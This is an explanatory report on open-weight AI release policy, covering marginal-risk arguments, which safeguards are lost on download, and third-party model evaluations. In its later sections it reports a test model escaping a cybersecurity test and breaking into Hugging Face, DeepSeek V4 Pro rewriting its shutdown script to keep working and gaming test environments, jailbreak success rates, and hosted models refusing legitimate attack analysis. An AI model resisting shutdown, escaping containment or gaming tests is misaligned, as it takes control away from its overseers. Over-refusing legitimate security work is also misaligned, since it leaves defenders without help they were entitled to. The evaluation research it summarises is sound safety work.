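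An ethics committee made up mostly of DeepSeek employees makes the decision. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it thinks them necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should protect evaluators from some of the pressure to meet a launch date. But the committee still includes people whose work depends on releasing models. Liu doubts that companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

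DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every release. The card or an accompanying technical report must name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results and give the reasons for the decision to release. The public would learn more from this than from a statement that the model had passed. However, DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 margin. Because its promise concerns models it releases, the public might learn little or nothing about a model it held back.

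DeepSeek's record on disclosure is mixed. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had assessed its models for public safety risks without releasing the results. More recently, the company commissioned Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are public.

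### More choices than publish or withhold

DeepSeek's levels mainly determine whether the public gets the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose intermediate forms of access in *Beyond the Binary*, with openness increasing as a developer demonstrates that a model is safe. They don't number their tiers, but the proposal has four broad outcomes.

Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only vetted researchers download it, much as the genetic archive dbGaP and the UK Biobank control access to sensitive data. Other researchers could run experiments on a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

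Özcan and colleagues also suggest that government AI safety institutes draw up the risk thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, so that developers don't set the standard alone. A developer might then submit a safety case, a structured argument linking specific safety claims to the evidence for them. DeepSeek's recorded margin could form the core of a safety case if an outside body were allowed to see that margin. The proposal's weakness is that it leaves the thresholds to be set later, whereas DeepSeek has at least said how it will sort its next model.

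Vetted downloads also carry the risk of a leak that can't be undone. Suppose 200 research groups each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With 20 groups it would be about 10%. A vetted download programme is therefore safest when it is small, but that makes it less useful as a substitute for open release. Sandboxes avoid this risk because the weights never leave the host, but they cost money to run, and the host decides which experiments to allow.

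### Who loses when weights stay private

A stricter test would leave the most capable models in the hands of the few companies that can build and host them. Those companies could raise prices, refuse customers or cut off a whole country. DeepSeek argues that open weights make users less dependent on any single point of failure. Governments have similar worries, and Özcan and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral presents its open models as a route to technological sovereignty. They concede that a tiered system might eventually leave most of the world without access to the strongest models, but think this could still be the safest course, especially if many governments agreed to it.

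That answer won't satisfy someone who regards concentrated power as a danger in its own right. A small group of companies or governments with exclusive use of very capable AI might become hard to dislodge, so withholding weights could be an irreversible mistake too. The argument from irreversibility favours a stricter test only if the harm from publishing is likely to be worse, or harder to repair, than the harm from concentration.

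Supporters of the test reply that it affects only the strongest models, and that anyone could still use, study and alter the rest. They add that governments could limit the power of hosted providers directly, for instance by requiring them to serve customers on equal terms or to let several independent hosts run the model. These measures are easier to reverse than the publication of weights. But they work only if governments are willing and able to enforce them, and a country with no large AI developer has little control over a foreign provider.

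The objection is most persuasive when the developer runs the test itself and keeps the analysis private. A company that sells access to its model can earn more by not giving the weights away. If it announced that a model had failed the L3 test, nobody outside could tell whether it was protecting the public or its revenue. Letting an independent body read the analysis would make it harder to use the test as a pretext, without publishing details that could help an attacker.

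Defenders also lose something when weights are withheld. DeepSeek's policy acknowledges that security teams can run open models locally and that outsiders use them to build new safety tools. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its network logs to another company could look for intruders with a downloaded model but not with a hosted one. A vetted-access programme might help a national security agency or a large university, but the hospital's three-person IT department would probably never apply.

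How much this matters varies by type of risk. In cybersecurity, defenders can use much the same skill as attackers to find a flaw and then repair it, sometimes within hours. A model that helps someone make a dangerous virus may also help others develop a vaccine, but testing and distributing it will take far longer. DeepSeek's separate ratings could reflect this difference, but the weights can only be released as a single package. A model rated L3 for biology and L1 for everything else therefore stays private unless DeepSeek finds the biological risk low enough or removes the ability that creates it.

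Users may also switch to a less careful developer. Suppose that after one company withholds its weights, 80% of would-be offenders switch to another downloadable model that is 90% as useful to them. Withholding the weights then prevents only 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, of the harm. Honest users may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its Claude Opus 4 could help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a combined benchmark. They caution that the benchmark didn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

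This objection is weaker when the withheld model is clearly ahead of everything people can download, because offenders then have no close substitute. It also weakens as more developers adopt similar rules, because users then have fewer less careful developers to choose from. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. However, one holdout with a strong model could still undo much of the benefit.

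### A lower limit or more caution

Most of this case is compatible with a single risk limit. The exposure example is a reason to count harm over the whole life of a release, and the 10% chance of a flaw is a reason to demand stronger evidence. A regulator could do both without tolerating less harm from a download than from a hosted service. If everyone knew that a model would cause exactly 0.9 units of harm over its lifetime, whether hosted or published, someone who would still forbid only the publication wants a lower limit for published weights.

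One reason for a stricter test before weights are published is that regulators change their minds. If they tighten the limit on harm from 1 to 0.5 next year, a hosted provider will have to comply, but a model already on people's computers will go on causing 0.9. A regulator who expects to tighten the limit may therefore want to hold downloadable weights to a stricter one now. This is still caution about uncertainty, but about the future limit rather than the model.

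A better argument for a lower limit is that published models accumulate. Suppose a regulator will accept three units of harm a year from all of one company's models together, and the company releases a new model every year. If the company hosts its models and retires each one when the next arrives, the current model can use the whole allowance. If it publishes them and people keep using each for three years, three models share the allowance, so each can cause only one unit a year even though the company's limit is the same. In practice the reduction should be smaller, since many offenders would switch to the new model and so would not add to the total.

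If releasing weights and offering API access would cause equal harm, a stricter limit for weights needs a moral reason, such as the view that a developer should not impose a risk that nobody can later withdraw. A regulator who holds this view should say so, because developers would otherwise spend money on better tests that could never change the decision.

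## The case for judging weights by the risk they add

A risk limit counts all the harm that people would do with a release. Supporters of the marginal-risk view subtract the harm that the same people would do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't.

In the earlier example, withholding a model prevented only 28% of the harm because most offenders switched to a slightly less useful download. If all of them can switch to an equally useful one, withholding the model prevents no harm. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes this argument in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He thinks that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep similar abilities from criminals elsewhere.

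But honest users can switch too, so supporters have to explain why honest users would lose more than offenders. One reason is that an offender needs only one model that is good enough for the crime, while honest users want different languages, prices, sizes and countries of origin. Another reason, from Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, is that if American developers stopped publishing weights, people around the world would rely on Chinese models, which Hedlin fears may be more dangerous. Better safeguards in an American model would mostly help honest users, since an offender could still choose the least protected download.

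Hall also describes how, in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model. The incident is good evidence for having at least one capable open model, but much weaker evidence for publishing another.

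### The argument since 2024

The best-known version of the argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They propose six steps for assessing a type of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
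4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six didn't establish that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open one. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models ran on ordinary laptops, and fine-tuning them to depict a particular person took far less skill than editing photographs by hand.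 The framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks, as they acknowledge, so it can't settle a release decision by itself.

The US government took up the idea in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised monitoring open-weight models without restricting those then available. NTIA (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

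NTIA also told officials to watch the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Restrictions work best during this period, before a published model has the ability. Comments collected in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* included estimates that the runway lasts six months to a year and a half.

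The evidence on hacking has changed a great deal since then. Thinking Machines recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, later reached a similar level. Lambert describes how Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 is out of date for today's models, even if their method is still sound.

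Lambert, who favours open models, had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in what some people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by that view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead. Neither the calm before October nor the disclosures that followed can show whether Lambert was right, because attackers may keep their successes quiet and a rise in disclosed flaws may partly reflect defenders finding more of them.

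### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines based its decision to publish Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026 mainly on marginal risk. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company asked whether releasing their weights would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models might make harmful abilities easier to use, since people could customise them and give them images and sound as well as text.

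Thinking Machines' internal tests had three parts, and in all three the company found results in line with those of other open-weight models. The first part covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the models used software tools. The third mixed harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages.

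Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI checked whether it broke the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open models and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The safeguard comparison is not very reassuring, because Inkling could match those models with safeguards that are just as easy to remove.

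The versions that Thinking Machines trained to comply with harmful requests provide better evidence, since their results didn't depend on refusals. They gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. However, training a model to comply isn't the same as teaching it more about weapons, and an attacker with specialist data might get further.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk, but its account gives no scores and doesn't define "material". Testers might have called Inkling comparable to the best model already available for download even if it had been 5% more useful to attackers.

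The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, and says its approach to safety will have to change too. The formula gives the same result, because when a model is well ahead of every existing download, most of the harm people do with it is harm they would not have done without it.

### What to compare a release with

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models. A reviewer using a different baseline could reach the opposite conclusion about the same release. In an invented example, a country would suffer 10 serious incidents a year without AI, 12 with only hosted models, and 18 with today's hosted and open models. A new open-weight release would bring the total to 19.

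| Baseline | Incidents a year before the release | Incidents the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hosted and open models | 18 | 1 |
| Hosted models only | 12 | 7 |
| No AI | 10 | 9 |

If the regulator allows a release to add two incidents, this one passes only when compared with everything available today, which is the right comparison for predicting the effect of blocking a single release. Comparing it with a world without AI gives the total number of incidents AI has added so far, most of which this developer didn't cause and can't undo.

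Reviewers who use hosted models as the baseline can easily confuse what a model can do with the harm it causes. A hosted model may be much better at hacking than a new downloadable model but lead to fewer attacks because of its provider's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine how well the hosted safeguards work rather than assume that a closed model is safe.

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability in July 2026, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2, the previous leading open-weight model, but was far behind the best American models. It also did not refuse to help with attacks. Kimi K3 therefore offered criminals a stronger hacking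 assistant than any they could already download, though a reviewer who compared it only with hosted models could conclude that it offered them nothing new.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations lack a shared baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models and uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert review to estimate how often each step of a crime would succeed.

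*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance for developers from Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommends the most intensive testing for an open model that exceeds the best closed models and simplified testing for one well below them. Under this rule alone, a model could be far better than any model already available for download and still get a light review. The framework partly corrects for this by calling for lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, and by telling developers to compare a release with existing tools as well. DeepSeek's levels, described earlier, use both the best open model and the closed frontier as reference points.

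Whatever the baseline, it also matters whether the increase in risk is stated in absolute or relative terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models depends on the field and on how researchers measure it. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, cover 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber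 ability.

| Field | Open-weight model | Gap | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

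These figures go out of date quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

AISI's July estimate of the gap between open and closed models in hacking was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the open model comparable to a closed one from June and judged that the gap had broadly held. The danger could still grow while the gap held, because both kinds of model had become much better at hacking. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

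There is far less public evidence on biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's test of several models on one ordinary question about a laboratory technique for preparing clinical samples. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and the answer from Claude Opus 5 at 75%, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One harmless question and one grader can't establish how the models compare on biological weapons, and the refusal is no evidence of what Opus 5.5 knew. An estimate of the gap in hacking can't substitute for evidence on biology, so a developer that relies on marginal risk in biology needs to run its own comparison there.

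A gap measured in months can also leave out differences in price. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A new model that is no more capable than its rivals may still add risk because it is cheap, as Thinking Machines recognised when it included accessibility in its assessment.

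### Ten small increases

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05^10 − 1), even though no reviewer saw an increase of more than 5%. A country that began with 20 serious incidents a year would end up with nearly 33.

In the first edition of their report (January 2025), Bengio and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. They wanted companies or regulators to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before using marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar warning about exponential growth and rejects comparison with a developer's previous open release as a reason to publish the next one. Even Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, accept that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up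 to a substantial one.

A developer could also exploit the rule. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that any increase looks smaller if a developer takes smaller steps. For example, a model that adds 20% to the risk would fail a test with a 5% limit, but four successive versions that each add about 4.7% would pass and together add the same 20%. The number of developers also matters, because ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

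The 5% in the example is the increase in total harm after offenders have switched from old models to new ones, so supporters can't use that switching to argue that the harm from ten releases doesn't accumulate. A better answer is that defences improve. If software companies and the police reduce total harm by 5% after each release, it is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 each time and stays almost flat. Kapoor and colleagues include future defences in their fifth step for this reason. Someone still has to measure total harm to find out whether defences are keeping up.

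If reviewers compared every model with a fixed baseline of the tools available before the first release, they would see the growth: 5% after one release, 28% after five and 63% after ten. They could then use a cumulative limit to decide when to stop approving releases. With a limit of 30 incidents a year, the first eight releases would pass and the ninth would fail, because it would bring the total to 31.

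The ninth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the eighth's. Developers would also have an incentive to publish before rivals used up the allowance. A regulator could reduce the rush by capping the increase in risk each year and dividing that allowance among developers. But it would then need to estimate very small changes in risk, and present tests are probably too crude for that.

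The fixed baseline is also less helpful once the total has passed the limit. Suppose the total is already 35 incidents and another developer wants to publish a model no better than the ones already available to download. Withholding this model won't reduce the total. The marginal-risk view is therefore right about the single release, and the regulator would do better to work on defences, or on getting all developers to hold back the next, more dangerous generation.

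If every developer follows the same reasoning, however, it can excuse harm that they could have prevented together. If ten companies publish equivalent models, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would have made no difference. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

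### Whether hosted developers can use the same argument

Once comparable weights are public, the provider of a hosted model might argue that its own filters no longer prevent much harm. Some companies have reserved the right to act on this argument. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

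OpenAI had a similar clause alongside its 2021 baseline, which helped decide whether a model was dangerous enough to need safeguards. The clause let the company relax those safeguards later if it confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

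Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards accurately. This is a serious problem when the competitor's model is hosted, but less so when anyone can download and test it. A company would find it much harder to show that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. Some offenders don't know that a suitable download exists, or would struggle to run it. If 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted service and only 200 would bother with a download, removing the filters could give up to 800 people help they would not otherwise have had. Some offenders might also combine two models and achieve more than with either alone. For accidents such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, whatever rivals have published.

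Developers of hosted models can therefore use the same argument, but it will often lead them to a different conclusion. Most people who can run a second open-weight model could already run the first, whereas a hosted service without filters gives an easier route to people who could run neither. Filters can hinder legitimate security work, as Hugging Face's investigators found, but a provider can reduce this problem by placing fewer restrictions on vetted security teams.

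A regulator could apply one marginal-risk rule to both kinds of release if it fixed the baseline and counted the whole increase in harm, including harm by people who would misuse a hosted model but never run a downloaded one. If the baseline is instead whatever competitors have released, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Open models are about five months behind in hacking, so a hosted provider could claim that its cyber filters had become pointless five months after each launch.

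The hosted developer's argument is strongest for protection against theft, because a thief gains little from stealing weights when equally capable ones are free. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to allow companies to use open models as a comparison when deciding how well to guard their own weights, but it is less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

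## Which safeguards are lost when weights are downloaded

All three views depend on how much of a model's safety comes from its weights and how much from the service around them. If nearly all of it comes from the weights, a downloaded copy is about as safe as the hosted version until someone tampers with it, but if most of it comes from the service, the copy is less safe from the start.

### Ten safeguards and four ways to use a model

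A person who wants to misuse a model may have an ordinary account with the provider, an account that allows fine-tuning, or a copy of the weights, tampered with or not, on a computer at home. In the table below, "working" means that a safeguard does its normal job, though some people will still get past it. "Weakened" means it hinders this person less than it would on the hosted service, and "gone" means it doesn't hinder them at all.

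| Safeguard | Hosted | Hosted fine-tuning | Weights used as supplied | Weights after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Working | Weakened | Weakened | Gone |
| Filters | Working | Working | Gone | Gone |
| Identity checks | Working | Working | Gone | Gone |
| Usage limits | Working | Working | Gone | Gone |
| Monitoring | Working | Working | Gone | Gone |
| Bans | Working | Working | Gone | Gone |
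| Patches | Working | Weakened | Gone | Gone |
| Withdrawal | Working | Working | Weakened | Weakened |
| Licence terms | Working | Working | Weakened | Weakened |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Working | Working | Working | Weakened |

These marks are rough judgements based partly on the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which lists measures discussed at a 2024 workshop.

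Six of the ten safeguards are lost at download, before anyone has altered the weights, because they are programs and procedures on the provider's servers and are not part of the downloaded file. For example, a provider may limit how many requests an account can send in an hour, but someone running the downloaded model is limited only by the speed of their hardware.

Users can switch off a filter that comes with the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and for companies that want to build them into products. Mistral recently released one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that runs an open model for its customers might well install it, but a fraudster running the same model would leave it out.

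Refusal training is less effective after a download because users can rephrase a refused request as many times as they like. Hosted fine-tuning can also weaken it, since customers train the model on their own examples. Hosted fine-tuning makes patches less reliable too. When a provider improves a filter, the change protects every customer at once. But if the provider fixes a flaw by retraining the main model, variants that customers trained from the older version keep the flaw until the provider retrains or retires them.

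Providers can withdraw a hosted model quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after the US government restricted that model and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 a day later. No government order could cut off access to downloaded copies of those weights in the same way. Download sites can only slow the spread of a published model, and they have to find each altered version separately.

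Licence terms are still legally binding after a download. They may deter an established company with a reputation to protect, but the developer can't see an anonymous user breaking them, and has no account to close if it finds out.

Removing dangerous training data is the only safeguard in the table that still works fully after the weights are downloaded. A model that never learned how to do something can't explain it, however the user phrases the question. API customers who fine-tune the model could try to teach it the missing material, but they would have to give their examples to the provider, which can inspect them. Someone with the weights can do the same training in private, so tampering weakens this safeguard.

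Tampering therefore changes only two rows of the table, refusals and missing knowledge, but these were the only safeguards still limiting what the person at home could get from the model.

A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can restore most of the lost safeguards. Partnership on AI points out that such hosts can monitor use much as application developers can. These safeguards protect the public from the host's customers, including careless ones, but a determined criminal will choose a host without them or run the model at home.

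### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

The table can't show how much each safeguard contributes. A developer with strong refusal training and a poor filter loses little protection when it publishes the weights, even though six rows change to "gone". To measure the loss, testers have to run the same weights with and without the service's safeguards.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) assesses the systemic risks of a model that DeepSeek released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, and the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

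These terms deal with the most obvious ways a client could influence a report. They can't remove a consultancy's interest in being hired again, but the unflattering results suggest that this interest didn't have much effect. The timing is a bigger weakness, because Concordia published its report in late November, more than three months after the model came out, so it couldn't inform the decision to publish the weights. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent, by contrast, worked with two safety firms to test its Hy4 model before release.

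The report covers 36 evaluations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), 16 test what the model can do, 13 test how it tends to behave and 7 test how well it resists attack. They cover hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia also compared the model with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Concordia AI also tried adaptive jailbreaks, in which testers change their approach whenever the model refuses. The model's safety score dropped by about 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points. If the drops were measured without guardrails, as seems likely, the guardrails made up for at most 47 of the 65 points lost in the worst area. The guarded service was much safer than the bare model, but a skilled attacker could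 still get a good deal of unsafe output from it.

The guardrails helped most in biology, so downloading the weights would remove the most protection there. Biology and hacking were the two areas where Concordia was most concerned about misuse. The model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might help people with tasks such as fixing failed laboratory experiments or interpreting DNA sequences. However, points on a safety score don't measure the share of criminals who succeed, so they can't be used directly in the formula for expected incidents.

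Concordia rated the model's dangerous abilities below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. In hacking, for example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On the marginal-risk view, that could justify publishing the weights even with weak safeguards. A regulator with a fixed limit on harm would still need to know how much harm people could do with the unguarded copy.

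### The shutdown test

In the best-known result, mentioned earlier, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated workplace where the model had a task to finish and a script would switch it off once the task was done. In one run without guardrails, the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

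Faisal notes that Concordia's public summary doesn't give the number of cases, which affects how reliable the difference is. With 25 cases in each condition, the results would be 10 without guardrails and 3 with them, and the usual 95% ranges for the true rates would overlap, at about 23% to 59% and 4% to 30%. With 250 cases in each condition, the ranges would be far apart.

Concordia also warns that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In the shutdown test, 80% of the unguarded runs contained signs of this. The 40% rate may be too low for ordinary use if the model behaves better than usual when it suspects a test, or too high if it treats the script as part of a puzzle. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than either rate if the model recognised the test about equally often in both.

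Concordia urges caution with these results and treats them as an early warning. It also found that the model sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could make a model look more capable on a benchmark than it is.

### Why testing without guardrails doesn't cover tampering

Concordia tested the model as a black box through an API, sending inputs and studying the outputs without examining or changing the weights. The guarded condition therefore resembles the table's hosted column, and the unguarded condition resembles the weights used as supplied. Neither condition corresponds to the last column.

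Suppose that two models both refuse every question about a certain poison, but only one learned the relevant chemistry in training. A tester who only reads their replies may be unable to tell them apart. A short round of fine-tuning could make that model answer in full, while the other would still be unable to give a useful answer. The tester can find this difference only by trying to change the weights. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says that input-output testing doesn't let auditors assess the risks from modified models.

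Jailbreak tests narrow this gap a little. If a jailbreak gets a correct answer out of a model, it shows that the model has the knowledge. A tampered copy could do at least as much as the unaltered model, since the attacker can leave its existing abilities alone. But a failed jailbreak doesn't show the most a tampered copy could do. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it by retraining it to comply with harmful requests, because only that kind of test shows what the model does once its refusals are gone.

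For V4 Pro, tampering may not be necessary. If an adaptive attacker can lower the safety score by 40 points or more just by rewording requests, many people will have no reason to learn how to fine-tune a very large model. Tampering would still save them from having to find a new wording for each request.

### GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7

Some models have few refusals to lose when their weights are downloaded. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

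GLM-5.2 rarely refused tasks like these even before anyone modified it, so an attacker who downloaded the weights had almost no refusal behavior to remove. Z.ai could add filters to its hosted service, but they wouldn't apply to anyone who ran the weights elsewhere.

The Next Web also reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology. SaferAI's unfinished benchmark can't have established this for Opus 4.7 in hacking, since a benchmark can't measure a model's ability on tasks it refuses. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, came to a broadly similar view. It found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. An attacker would probably get more from a slightly weaker model that always helps than from a stronger one that nearly always refuses.

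SaferAI compared two companies' products, though, not two ways of releasing one model. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more and still published the weights. Some of Opus 4.7's refusals may have come from filters around the model, and these would be lost if Anthropic published the weights. Outsiders can't measure how many without Anthropic's help, because they would have to test Opus 4.7 with the filters off, as Concordia did with V4 Pro.

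Anthropic's tests of the newer GLM-5.3 have the same limitation. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with what SaferAI found for the previous version.

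Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for AI models. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated person could do with each. This fairly compares the options open to an attacker, but it is less fair as a ranking of how well each developer trained its model, because only the closed models are tested with filters on.

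A high refusal rate isn't good in itself, because a model may also refuse harmless requests. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after a hosted model refused to analyse the attack on their systems. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* points out that this also kept sensitive logs and stolen credentials on their own machines. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything.

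Hosting doesn't guarantee good safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because both models are closed, their developers can at least block a jailbreak once they know about it.

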